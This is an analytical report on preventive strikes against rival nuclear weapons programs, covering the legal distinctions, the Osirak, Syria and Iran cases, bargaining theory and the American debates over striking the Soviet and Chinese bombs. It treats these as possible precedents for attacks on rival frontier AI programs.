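# Preventive Strikes on Rival Weapons Programs as Precedents for AI

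## What counts as a preventive strike, and the cases compared here

A preventive strike is an attack on a rival that is not about to attack, meant to stop it from becoming a greater threat later. The best-known examples concern nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union and, later, China's nuclear plants, but did neither. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium plants. These cases have drawn new attention because some analysts think states may come to see a rival's most advanced AI program the same way, as the source of a future advantage that they can still prevent.

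### Prevention and preemption

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and four coauthors, distinguishes preventive from preemptive strikes by motive. A state strikes preventively when it expects or fears a later fight and would rather have it now. Usually it foresees a power shift, meaning a change in how well each side would do in a war. A state strikes preemptively when it believes a rival is about to attack and wants to strike first.

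Israel has carried out both a preemptive and a preventive strike. In June 1967 its leaders believed that Egypt and its allies were preparing a coordinated assault, so Israeli aircraft struck first and destroyed the Arab air forces. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no bomb and no attack under way, but Israeli leaders feared what it would do years later. An Iraqi promise of good behavior would have done little to reassure them, because nothing could make a stronger Iraq keep it (theorists call this a commitment problem).

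RAND calls the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war in a century. Preventive wars are also uncommon, but they happen more often. Readers therefore have some reason to doubt a government's claim that its attack is preemptive.

Osirak also shows how the two can be confused. The reactor was about to start up, and the Israelis thought that bombing it afterwards would spread unacceptable radioactive fallout. They therefore had a deadline for acting, even though the danger itself was years away. The strike was preventive because Iraq was not about to attack anyone, but such a deadline is easy to mistake for an imminent attack.

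### Why governments say "preemptive"

What counts as a preventive strike is largely a legal question. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers dispute whether this covers an attack that has not yet begun. RAND reports that most think an older customary right to forestall an attack survived the Charter, but also that commentators disagree about which view is the majority's.

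The usual test for that right goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed to the American side of the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer used by rebels against British rule in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that self-defence required a necessity "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". A preemptive strike can pass this test, but a preventive one almost by definition cannot, because a state that fears an attack years away still has other means.

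A high-level panel that reported to the United Nations (2004) defended keeping the line at imminent threats. Its example of a real but not imminent threat was a hostile state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons. The panel argued that in such a case there is time to put the evidence to the Security Council, which may lawfully authorize even a preventive attack, and that if the Council refuses, there is still time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. It also argued that allowing one state to act alone on its own estimate of a distant danger sets a precedent for every state to do so. The weak point is the reliance on the Council, which RAND's researchers thought extremely unlikely ever to authorize such an attack, if only because all five permanent members would have to acquiesce.

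Critics of the *Caroline* test argue that it suits armies massing on a border but fails against weapons that arrive without warning. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has proposed that a state may strike in the last window of opportunity to stop an attack that is almost certain to come. According to RAND, the 1981 strike on Osirak would have been lawful under this standard, assuming that Iraq would have attacked Israel once it had the bomb. Nobody at the time could have verified that large assumption. Scholars at the Israel Democracy Institute point out that the Security Council treated the raid as unlawful.

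A government that can call its strike preemptive claims a recognized right, whereas admitting to prevention usually means conceding that it has no such right. In its 2002 national security strategy, the Bush administration stretched "preemption" to cover attacks on threats that were not yet imminent. The Israeli military used the word for its attack on Iran in June 2025, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and security. When Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, its defense minister announced a "preemptive" strike "to remove threats", as Mazumdaru (2026) reported in *Israel says launched 'preemptive' strike against Iran*. Yet Israel confirmed that it had prepared the operation with the United States for many months. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) treats this preparation as a sign of preventive war,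 begun while Iran's forces were still fairly easy to destroy.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave a stranger justification for the American attack. He argued that American forces faced an imminent danger because Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would probably respond by hitting American bases. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines this claim. If this reasoning held, a state could make almost any preventive strike preemptive by having an ally plan to attack first. Rubio later backed away from the statement.

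Breaking the rule had few consequences this time. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that the February attack went beyond self-defence. Even Schmitt, who had been open to a legal case for the June 2025 strikes, saw none for this one. Canada and Australia still supported the operation within hours, and Germany's chancellor said that classifying it under international law would have little effect. The article attributes part of this leniency to Iran's own conduct, especially its killing of thousands of protesters in January 2026. A strike on a country in better standing might well meet a harsher response.

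### The two routes to a bomb

Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a weapon. People commonly take the uranium figure to mean enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

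The uranium route to a bomb requires enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are almost identical chemically, so separating them is slow and expensive. Most modern plants do it with long rows of fast-spinning centrifuges. Typical power reactors use uranium with 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade material has 90 percent or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

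Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20 percent uranium-235. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 20 percent, a plant must remove about 965 of the other 993 atoms. To go from there to 90 percent, it must remove only about 27 more. Atom counts are a rough guide to effort, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly estimates that enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to make weapons-grade material.

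The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns, in steps, into plutonium-239. Workers then dissolve the used fuel in nitric acid and extract the plutonium, as Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) describes. This second stage, reprocessing, needs its own plant because the used fuel is highly radioactive. For a long time, plutonium was easier to make than enriched uranium, but it needed a complex bomb, while enriched uranium worked in a simple one. Centrifuges have made the uranium route more attractive by making enriched uranium easier to produce, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*.

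Bombing a reactor can leave a program with less to rebuild from than bombing an enrichment plant. A reactor is a large fixed structure that gives off heat, so satellites have a fair chance of finding it. If a program has only one reactor, bombing it ends plutonium production, and bombing it before it has run leaves no plutonium to hide. Israel struck both Osirak and the Syrian reactor before they had run. Bombing an enrichment plant destroys its centrifuges and the capacity to enrich more uranium. But uranium already enriched may survive, in containers small enough to move by truck, and so may the skill to build more centrifuges. Both help with reconstitution, the rebuilding of a program after an attack, often in a different form or place.

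On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day instead. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The number of sites also matters. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the attacks on Iran, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann observes that Iraq and Syria each had one main chokepoint when Israel struck. For Iran, he lists six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set the program back significantly, and he rates the chance of success as substantially lower.

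### What a frontier AI program consists of

A frontier AI program is the people, chips, data centers, power supply and software that produce the most capable AI models. Specialized factories called foundries make the chips. Data centers house large numbers of these chips and use large amounts of electricity to run them. Researchers and engineers use this computing power to train a model. The trained model consists of numbers called model weights, which people can copy like any other file.

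Nineteen years after *Striking First*, Mueller returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The chapter's possible targets include laboratories, foundries, data centers, power lines, the models themselves and the people behind them, including investors. An attacker might use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination or threats. Mueller notes that states have already used or considered nearly all of these methods against nuclear programs or an enemy's conventional weapons.

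Some analysts expect such attacks because a rival may seem about to reach AGI (AI that matches people at most mental work), or even superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them), and become too powerful to catch. A state that got there first might also strike to keep its lead. One group of authors argues that the threat of mutual sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), will deter every side from trying for dominance.

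### The cases

States have attacked nuclear facilities more often than the famous raids suggest. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iraq's attacks on the Iranian power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. These wartime cases are useful evidence of what bombs do to a nuclear plant, but much weaker evidence about the decision to attack in peacetime.

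Officials have also seriously discussed or planned many strikes that they did not carry out, which this report calls considered strikes. India came close to attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and the United States weighed an attack on North Korea in 1994. Leaving such cases out would bias any comparison, since only the decisions that ended in bombing would remain. The five main cases include two considered strikes.

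| Case | Date | Would-be attacker | Target | Strike made? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and the Soviet Union | Late 1940s and 1950s | United States | Soviet Union and its young nuclear arsenal | No | The Soviet arsenal grew |
| US and China | Early 1960s | United States | Chinese nuclear plants | No | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Osirak | 1981 | Israel | Iraqi research reactor | Yes | Reactor destroyed; wider effect still in dispute |
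| Syria | 2007 | Israel | Reactor at al-Kibar, not yet running | Yes | Reactor wrecked; Syria bulldozed the site |
| Iran | June 2025, and again from February 2026 | Israel and the United States | Enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | Yes | Known enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged in 2025; inspectors still shut out in November 2026 |

Two of the cases are harder to compare with the rest. The Soviet Union had the bomb from 1949, so an American attack after that would have risked a nuclear reply, which no other attacker in the table had to fear from its target. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the opening attacks killed the supreme leader, and President Trump spoke of obliterating the country's military potential, so the effect of bombing nuclear sites will be hard to separate from the effect of the rest of the war.

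### What each kind of evidence can show

The best evidence for the two American cases is the declassified record, which shows what officials feared and which options they were considering. The options against China included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. No document can prove what a strike would have achieved. The estimates in the files are forecasts, often by people who were arguing for or against an attack.

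Memoirs and interviews fill some gaps, but the witnesses have reputations to protect. President George W. Bush recalled that when Israel's prime minister asked him to bomb the Syrian reactor, he thought the mission would be militarily easy but refused because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would produce "severe blowback". His account is useful evidence of his motive, but he published it after leaving office, when the outcome was known.

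After a strike, investigators can learn about its effects from inspections, satellite images and the testimony of the target's own scientists, but a claim that bombing delayed a program always rests on a guess about what would have happened without it. A state that has just been bombed also has little reason to let investigators in. Syria cleared its site before the IAEA could examine the remains. Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed plants since June 2025, and in November 2026 the United States and three European governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Hürriyet Daily News reports that the newer war has brought further hits on nuclear facilities, which will make the 2025 damage even harder to assess.

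Statistical studies can compare many countries, but there have been only a handful of strikes outside an ongoing war. Attackers also choose targets they think they can destroy, so a high success rate against single reactors is a poor guide to how well strikes would work against a dispersed program.

Theories and models of conflict over AI are only as reliable as their assumptions, especially those about what leaders will believe. Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability will depend less on how fast AGI approaches than on what decision-makers expect of it. Old nuclear files are useful evidence about such expectations because they record, sometimes week by week, how officials talked themselves into or out of fearing a rival's weapon.

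## Why a state might strike before a rival grows stronger

A state that fears a rival's future strength still needs a reason to attack rather than settle, because war harms both sides and a rival that expects an attack while it is still weak has good reason to offer concessions. The bargaining theory of war explains preventive strikes mainly by the commitment problem, meaning that the rival cannot credibly promise to keep to a settlement once it grows stronger. An Iraqi promise would therefore have given Israel little assurance in 1981.

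### Why a deal should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows why war is puzzling with an example in which two players must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player ($50 minus the $20 cost). Because a fight wastes $40 in total, both players do better with any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70.

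The result needs only mild assumptions: the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, they accept that there is some true probability of winning, and they can divide the thing in dispute. The last assumption matters less than it seems. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. But the loser could reject the outcome of the draw and fight anyway.

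That leaves two broad reasons why rational states might go to war. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to bluff about it. Or they may have all the information they need but still be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

### How a power shift destroys the deal

A simple model has two rounds, today and tomorrow. In each round, a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1, which could be territory, influence or anything else they both want. If they fight today, the declining state wins with probability 0.8, and the winner keeps the prize in both rounds. If they fight tomorrow, the declining state's chance is only 0.3. War leaves each side worse off by a share *c* of the prize in the round when they fight and in any later round.

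If the declining state fights today, it gets 0.8 − *c* in each of two rounds, or 1.6 − 2*c* in total. Under peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will be strong and will offer only 0.3 − *c*, just enough to make fighting not worthwhile. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 − *c*, so the declining state fights whenever *c* is below 0.3.

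Suppose *c* is 0.1. The declining state gets 1.4 by fighting and at most 1.2 by waiting, so it attacks, and the rising state gets only 0.2 over the two rounds. Both would have preferred a deal that gave the declining state three quarters of the prize in each round, for totals of 1.5 and 0.5. But the declining state knows today that the rising state could keep the peace tomorrow by handing over just 0.2 of the prize, and that nobody could make it hand over 0.75.

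Whether the declining state attacks depends on the size and speed of the power shift. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.6, it would never attack in this example, however small the losses from war, because the rising state could compensate it with a larger share of today's prize. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the surplus from peace, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. When power shifts slowly, there is time for many small concessions.

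The exact threshold depends on details that are hard to know in practice. The 0.3 figure assumes that tomorrow the rising state keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's version of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings. Making the same change to the example lowers the threshold to 0.1.

How long the damage lasts matters too. Fearon's model runs for ever, and the states pay for a war only once. The declining state attacks when

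δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining state's one-time cost, and δ is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. For a very patient state δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side almost vanishes, so even a modest power shift can justify war. In Powell's version, war also destroys a fraction *d* of the prize in every later round. A very patient state then attacks when the shift, multiplied by 1 − *d*, is greater than *d*. With a shift of 0.5, as in the example, it attacks if war would destroy less than a third of the prize.

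In these models, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not think its rival is wicked or expect an attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia might never have invaded, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid a war while they were weaker, but nobody would have believed they would keep that promise once they no longer had to. Fearon claims only that this logic probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

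The rising state can lower the risk of attack by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. The modern equivalent would be to hand over fissile material or dismantle a plant. This reassures a rival more than a promise does because it limits what the state will be able to do. But the state also loses part of the advantage that made the program attractive.

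### What prosperity changes

In bargaining models of war, growth in itself does not make states less likely to fight. If the prize and the costs of war both grow tenfold, the choice stays the same. Powell's model sets the prize at 1 and counts war damage as a fraction of it, so the prize's absolute size never enters. Fearon likewise measures the costs of war relative to what a state could win. Many people nonetheless expect richer states to be more careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out a hopeful version of this view, in which AI brings so much growth that scarcity largely disappears as a source of conflict, alongside the older worry that uneven growth and power shifts cause wars.

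The table applies this to the two-round example. When *c* is 0.4, the declining state would get nothing from a war tomorrow, so the most it can get from peace is the whole of today's prize.

| Prize per round | Cost of war per round | Cost as a share of the prize | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Fight |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 14 | 12 | Fight |
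| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 8 | 10 | Peace |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 15.2 | 12.6 | Fight |

As the last row shows, prosperity makes a strike more attractive if the prize grows and the cost of the attack does not. This could easily happen with a limited air raid, since aircraft and bombs don't necessarily become more expensive as the economy they protect grows.

Prosperity discourages a declining state from attacking if it raises the share of wealth that war would destroy. A rich economy may depend on power grids, ports and supply chains that are easy to wreck, and rich voters may tolerate fewer casualties. Prosperity can also discourage an attack by lowering the share of wealth at risk from the rival. Suppose wealth grows tenfold, the value of what is in dispute stays the same, and war destroys a fixed fraction of all wealth. A war that once would have destroyed a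 tenth of the disputed value would now destroy as much as the whole of it, so attacking would make no sense.

*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) argues that today's rich democracies are roughly in this position. Taking wealth from a modern economy slows its growth, which hurts the countries that trade with it. In one of Coe's illustrations, a democracy considers imposing a 10 percent tax on a closely linked economy. If the tax lowered that economy's annual growth from 3 percent to 2.9988 percent, the democracy's citizens would end up poorer. This result depends heavily on the very distant future. Coe discounts later years at about 3 percent a year, and growth almost exactly cancels the discount, so output centuries from now counts nearly as much as this year's.

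Even if Coe is right about wealth, a government considering a strike on a weapons program may be worried about conquest or nuclear blackmail instead. Either would put everything it owns at risk, including whatever it has gained by growing richer. The share at risk depends on what leaders think the rival would do with its new strength, and only the historical cases can show how much their country's prosperity weighed against that fear.

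Economic growth can also weaken a state's promises. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, which applies the commitment problem to AI, Patell and Guest (2026) note that a sum that looks very large today might seem trivial after an AI-driven boom. A state that had backed its promise with a fixed financial penalty could then break the promise cheaply, just when its rivals most needed to rely on it.

### When the attacker cannot see the program

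In the example so far, everyone knows that the power shift is coming, but a government watching a suspected weapons program has to judge whether the program exists and how close it is to producing a weapon.

The program is also a choice, unlike a growing population or economy. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid power shifts come from decisions to invest in military strength, and that this substantially changes the theory. If a rival can see the investment in time, it can threaten to attack before the investment pays off. Investing would then only bring on a war, so the state does not invest, the rival has nothing to attack, and the threat of preventive war keeps the peace.

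If a state can hide its investment in a weapon, it may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it once it is too late to stop. Its rival knows this and cannot assume that no program exists, because building in secret would be safe if the rival never attacked on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro conclude that states may strike without conclusive evidence, including against a country that is not building the weapon.

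A small change to the example shows roughly how much evidence a government would want before attacking. Suppose the two states divide the prize according to their strength, so the declining state gets 0.8 today. Tomorrow it gets 0.8 again if its rival had no weapons program, and 0.3 if its rival had one. It attacks only if the probability of a program is greater than 4*c*. If *c* is 0.1, that probability must be above 40 percent. If better weapons cut *c* to 0.05, it only has to be above 20 percent. So a state that loses less by attacking will act on weaker evidence, and more of its targets will turn out to have had no program.

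Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model how the decision to strike develops over time. One state works on a bomb while a second monitors its progress imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the second state waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent, rather than attacking as soon as it learns of the program, because a program can stall for years and a war against a stalled program would be wasteful. Waiting is risky, since the program may advance without the second state noticing.

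The outcome therefore depends a good deal on chance, which affects when the program makes progress and when the other side finds out. According to Bas and Coe, the same two states with the same interests could go through a crisis that fades, a surprise nuclear test, or possibly a "mistaken" war over a program that was less advanced than the attacker believed. In their model, the danger of preventive war ends once the bomb exists, and the two sides then settle without fighting, on terms that reflect the new owner's greater strength. A state considering a strike thus has a deadline, but it can only estimate when that deadline will come.

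Intelligence matters in both theories, for somewhat different reasons. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, it matters most whether a government can detect a rival's decision to build, because if it can, the threat of attack may make a strike unnecessary. In Bas and Coe's theory, a government may know that a program exists but not how far along it is. Good information about the program's progress lets the government put off an attack, while poor information leads it to attack too early or too late.

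However, sabotage, better intelligence and the ability to attack can increase the danger they are meant to reduce, according to Chicago Policy Review's summary of the work, *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. Coe's dissertation explains one way this can happen. If attacking becomes easier for the United States, some countries will be deterred from starting a program. But the United States will also be less willing to make concessions for an agreement, because it could attack instead, and without agreements there may be more wars or more bombs.

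States can reach agreements in this framework despite the commitment problem, because the watching state can punish cheating. In a separate paper on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach one either early, when the program is still crude, or late, when it seems close to success. The punishment for cheating is sanctions in an early deal and immediate conflict in a late one. A late deal must also be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse a modest offer now and keep building.

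More information can also bring a war closer. Powell criticizes theories that blame war mainly on uncertainty, and uses Britain in the 1930s as a counterexample. British leaders kept making concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as they grew more certain. Shortly before the war began, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. This example is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's model, in which transparency keeps the peace because the rival can respond to a threat by abandoning its program. Transparency helps much less against a rival that will not back down.

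### Strikes that only buy time

The basic models treat war as a single event that settles the dispute, with one side winning and keeping the prize. An air raid on a reactor settles much less, because the target's government and most of its scientists survive and may start rebuilding the program the next day. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object more generally that the standard account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. If both states survive the fighting, the rising state's promises may be no more believable than before.

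The example can also include a limited strike. Suppose the game runs for many rounds, and the declining state receives 0.8 of the prize in each round before the power shift and 0.3 in each round afterwards. A raid uses up 0.2 of one round's prize and postpones the shift by one round. The delay gains the state 0.5, so the raid is worthwhile. But one round later the rival has rebuilt, and the declining state faces the same choice again.

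If nothing else has changed, the state will keep attacking. If it must attack every round, it is left with an average of 0.6 of the prize per round. A full war that settled the matter would leave it with 0.7 per round, after losses of 0.1 in every round. Raids match that only if each one delays the rival by at least two rounds. So a government whose raids achieve shorter and shorter delays may be tempted to start a much larger war, especially if it believes, perhaps wrongly, that this would end the problem.

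Conditions usually do change after one attack, because the rival has good reason to bury, disperse or hide what it rebuilds. Suppose a second raid brings a loss of 0.3 and works only half the time. The expected gain is then 0.25, which is less than the loss, so the declining state does better to accept the weaker position it had hoped to avoid. Hiding the program also leaves that state with worse information, which brings back the problem of attacking on suspicion.

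Delay can still be useful. In the meantime, the rival may change its government, lose interest in the weapon or accept a deal. Anyone defending a limited strike should be able to say which of these is likely, because delay alone only postpones the decision.

A state may also attack to avoid the cost of continued deterrence, even if it expects no shift in power. In Powell's account, a state must buy forces year after year to deter a rival, and the total cost exceeds the expected cost of a war to remove the threat. Coe explains the 2003 American invasion of Iraq this way, arguing that continued arming had made peace more expensive than war. Repeated raids and the monitoring between them add to these recurring costs.

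### Doubts about the theory

Leaders may not calculate in this way. The models treat a state as one person weighing gains against losses, whereas the leaders who order an attack often enjoy the political benefits while soldiers and civilians suffer most of the harm. Fearon deliberately leaves such motives out of his analysis, though he says they are very important in practice. He also notes that if leaders judged their military prospects rationally, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes convince them that the rival is stronger than they thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often do revise their view of how willing a rival is to fight.

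This objection applies more to the numbers than to the basic logic. No government can know that its chance of victory will fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and one that badly overestimates the fall will attack when a better-informed government would have waited. But a leader can believe that a rival's promises will be worthless in ten years without calculating the odds. The theory is better at showing which beliefs could lead to an attack than at predicting when one will happen.

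The more serious difficulty is that most power shifts happen without war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, a count of wars leaves out the power shifts that ended peacefully.

The theory can explain some of these quiet cases. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic growth very rarely causes large and rapid shifts in power, and slow shifts leave room for bargaining. Weapons programs can produce faster shifts, but Debs and Monteiro argue that the threat of attack may prevent many programs from starting. This second explanation is hard to test because programs that never began leave few traces.

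*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. If so, two governments could face the same power shift with the same information, and only one of them would attack. A handful of strikes and near-strikes would then be a poor basis for estimating how often such a situation ends in war. They can still show whether officials worried about what the theory predicts they would: how fast the rival was gaining, what they would lose by attacking, and how sure they were of their information.

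## American records of strikes considered against the Soviet and Chinese bomb programs

After 1945, the United States had the strength to attack two hostile communist states, the Soviet Union and China, while they were building the bomb. In each case some officials wanted to attack, but the president held back. Declassified memoranda, minutes and diaries show how large a power shift officials expected, what they expected to lose by attacking, and how much they knew about each program, so historians can compare their reasoning with the theory.

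### Calls for war during the American monopoly

The debate over striking the Soviet bomb program began within weeks of the end of the Second World War. In September 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the first atomic bombs, told the *New York Times* that if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons, the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities. RAND's study of striking first, which covers this debate in detail, also quotes a letter Groves sent to Congress in January 1946. He wrote that only two outcomes were acceptable, an enforceable world agreement outlawing atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its allies.

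Groves wanted to hit a weapons program, but most of the others who favored striking first were thinking of a general war. Henry Arnold, the commander of the Army Air Forces, told an interviewer in 1946 that the only way to defend against the atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". Staff and students at the Air War College concluded in June 1948 that attacking before the Soviets had atomic weapons seemed the only lasting way to secure the country. Airmen had an obvious interest in a strategy that needed a large air force, and civilian leaders knew it. But a board that included army generals and admirals, and that watched the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, also wanted Congress to rethink what counted as aggression so that the United States could act first. Some civilians, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, proposed using the American atomic monopoly to force Moscow to accept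 international control.

RAND's researchers describe the advocates of preventive war as a small, vocal minority. Their real number may have been somewhat larger. The historian Gian Gentile points out that leaders who favored preventive war were often cryptic about it, because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

The opponents were blunter. Henry Stimson, secretary of war when the United States dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, called the idea "worse than nonsense" and thought Americans would be "terribly miscast" as conquerors. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, called it immoral and stupid.

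President Truman showed little interest in preventive war. In May 1948, as the Soviets began to interfere with Allied traffic to Berlin, he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to put aside their plans for atomic war and prepare for a conventional one. He reversed course as the crisis grew, and in September he approved a policy that required the forces to be ready to use atomic weapons but left the decision to the president. RAND found no evidence for some historians' claim that senior defense officials urged him to start a preventive war during the Berlin blockade.

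In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a bomb sooner than Washington had expected. In Bas and Coe's model, a government watching a rival's program waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. Because Washington misjudged the date, the Soviets had the bomb before Truman had to decide whether to attack.

### Why NSC 68 rejected war

The Soviet test prompted Truman to order a review of national strategy. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the small team that wrote it between February and April 1950, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. Their paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), set out four courses: carry on as before, withdraw into isolation, go to war soon, or build up political, economic and military strength much faster. It recommended the buildup. RAND dates Truman's approval to April 1950, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War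 Defense* (2000) notes that he had not formally approved the paper when the Korean War began in June, so its case against preventive war was at first only advice.

The drafters saw a powerful argument for war in the possibility that democracies might be unable to mobilize against Moscow without the pressure of war. But they found the reasons against war compelling, and these were of quite different kinds.

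One argument against a preventive strike on the Soviet Union was that the United States did not have enough atomic striking power to win. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to drop them on Soviet targets, but a committee of the Joint Chiefs had concluded a year earlier that even an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. NSC 68 also concluded that such an attack would do great damage but would not make the Kremlin give in.

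Soviet armies made this shortfall dangerous. After the first blow, Moscow could still have used its ground forces to overrun most or all of Europe and Asia, and the United States, having demobilized, could not have stopped them. The drafters expected a long war in which Western Europe would lose its free institutions and much of its capacity to recover. The bargaining model counts such losses as part of the cost of war. They would have been very large, and many would have fallen on people the United States was trying to protect.

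Those allies also mattered politically. The drafters thought that many Americans would doubt that a surprise attack was just, and that a larger share of Western Europeans would, especially after a Soviet occupation that would "liquidate articulate opponents". American bombers also needed forward bases, and Britain might soon be too exposed to Soviet atomic attack to provide them. In July 1950, American officials asked their British counterparts about attacking the Soviet Union if China entered the Korean War, and the British did not support the idea.

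The moral objection was partly about what an attack would do to Americans. NSC 68 stated that the public would probably rally behind the war, but that the shock of responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". This claim is weaker than Wallace's, since it concerns the attacker's character and morale as much as the victims. It was also practical, because a government that had shocked its own citizens would have to keep them fighting for years.

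Finally, the drafters foresaw "appalling tasks" in restoring order after an American victory. In the chapter on isolation, they considered a successful American surprise attack after Soviet forces had occupied most of Eurasia. They said less about governing Russia itself. They worried that victory would leave the contest of ideas almost unchanged, amid ruins and resentment.

More bombs and larger armies could answer the two military objections but could do much less about the others. The National Security Council paper called the moral and political considerations "imponderable" but no less important. It ruled out preventive war but left room for preemption if a Soviet attack was under way or imminent.

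NSC 68 combined this restraint with a forecast that by 1954 the Soviets would be able to seriously damage vital centers in the United States by surprise attack. Two large arsenals facing each other might then act as "an incitement to war". In theory, this forecast gave the United States a strong motive to fight in 1950 or to use its lead to demand concessions. But NSC 68 stated that the United States was not prepared to threaten atomic attack to extract an agreement, and it expressed doubt that Moscow would keep any agreement it could profitably break. It instead recommended a rapid buildup in the hope that this would postpone the date when a surprise attack looked attractive to the Kremlin, and that the Soviet system would change in the meantime.

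### Eisenhower's doubts

The Korean War led advocates of preventive war to speak publicly again. On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, told a crowd in Boston that the United States should become "the first aggressor for peace". Truman rebuked him. Days later Major General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air University, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to, and the air force removed him. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, wrote a memorandum proposing to widen the war to China and bomb the Soviet Union if it joined in. Truman called it "Top Secret malarky".

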